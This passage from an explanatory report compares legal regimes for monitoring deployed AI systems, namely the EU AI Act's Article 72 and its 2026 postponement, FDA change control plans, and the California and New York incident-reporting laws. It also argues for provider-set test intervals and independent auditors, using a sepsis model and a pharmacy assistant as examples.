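| FDA change control plans | Makers of medical devices who choose to use one | Keep to the updates agreed in advance | Final guidance August 2025 | Mainly performance and safety |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier (the most advanced) models | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Since January 2026 | Safety |
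| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 | Safety |

Article 72 of the AI Act sets no test interval. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, providers must have a written monitoring plan and "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" performance data, in proportion to the system's risks. The data must let them check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

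Those requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as some biometric systems. For AI in regulated products, including many medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The regulation did not postpone Article 72 itself, which formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but in practice there is little to check until the postponed requirements apply.

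A sepsis score sold in the EU would probably fall under the 2028 date, while the pharmacy's assistant may not count as high-risk. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Act therefore might not require anyone to monitor an older sepsis score, even if it becomes less accurate as its patients change, though medical device rules may still apply.

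The requirements address bias, poor accuracy or robustness, attacks and unpredictable behaviour, so they touch on all five dimensions. They address reliability mostly under unpredictable behaviour.

In the United States, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers updates to medical devices. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a manufacturer with an approved plan can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each one. For example, the vendor of a sepsis model might list recalibration to each hospital's patients. Such a plan makes a known kind of drift easier to repair, but it doesn't by itself ensure that anyone notices the drift.

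On 30 September 2025, the FDA requested comments by 1 December on how to measure the real-world performance of AI-enabled medical devices, including how to detect drift (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists triggers for monitoring and plans for responding among the topics. The request concerns performance and safety, and imposes no duty on manufacturers.

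The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the deadlines for reporting incidents in California and New York. Both laws concern severe incidents at frontier model developers, so the pharmacy would not have to report under either. A reporting deadline also doesn't determine how often a developer must look for incidents.

### Should the law set a schedule?

A legal minimum for how often tests run would be easy to enforce, because an inspector could check whether the tests took place. It would also stop a company from testing less when money is short. Workshop attendees asked NIST for more guidance on monitoring, and Davis and colleagues want policymakers to press vendors for clear maintenance plans and prompt updates. Neither group proposes one interval for everyone.

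EU lawmakers have made the monitoring rules more flexible. The original Act required a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* still shows. In the 2026 regulation, lawmakers replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, arguing that providers can then tailor monitoring to their own organisation. That leaves providers of the listed uses three months between the guidance deadline and the date the requirements apply.

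In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The delay also had a practical cause. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management.

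The case against a single test interval is strong, because even the pharmacy needs some tests every minute and others once a month. A better rule would require each provider to write down its own intervals and triggers, with reasons, and would let regulators check that the provider follows them. Providers could already include these in their Article 72 monitoring plans.

The case for outside testers is stronger. Davis and colleagues argue that hospitals have a right and a duty to check models locally, whoever made them. When the University of Michigan studied the Epic sepsis model, it found much weaker performance than Epic had reported. In Austin, the school district found violations in its own bus videos. Under EU law, the AI Office, which supervises certain systems built on general-purpose models, may appoint independent experts and auditors to help it.

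The main objections concern access and continuity. Ten of the sources in Naveed and colleagues reported problems with privacy or data governance, such as policies against sending records to an outside service. Workshop attendees complained that third-party evaluations are often one-off, and asked how to build lasting arrangements. An auditor who tests the assistant only in January will miss a fault that begins in March. The pharmacy could reduce both problems by letting an auditor test the assistant every month with a private set of questions that requires no customer records.
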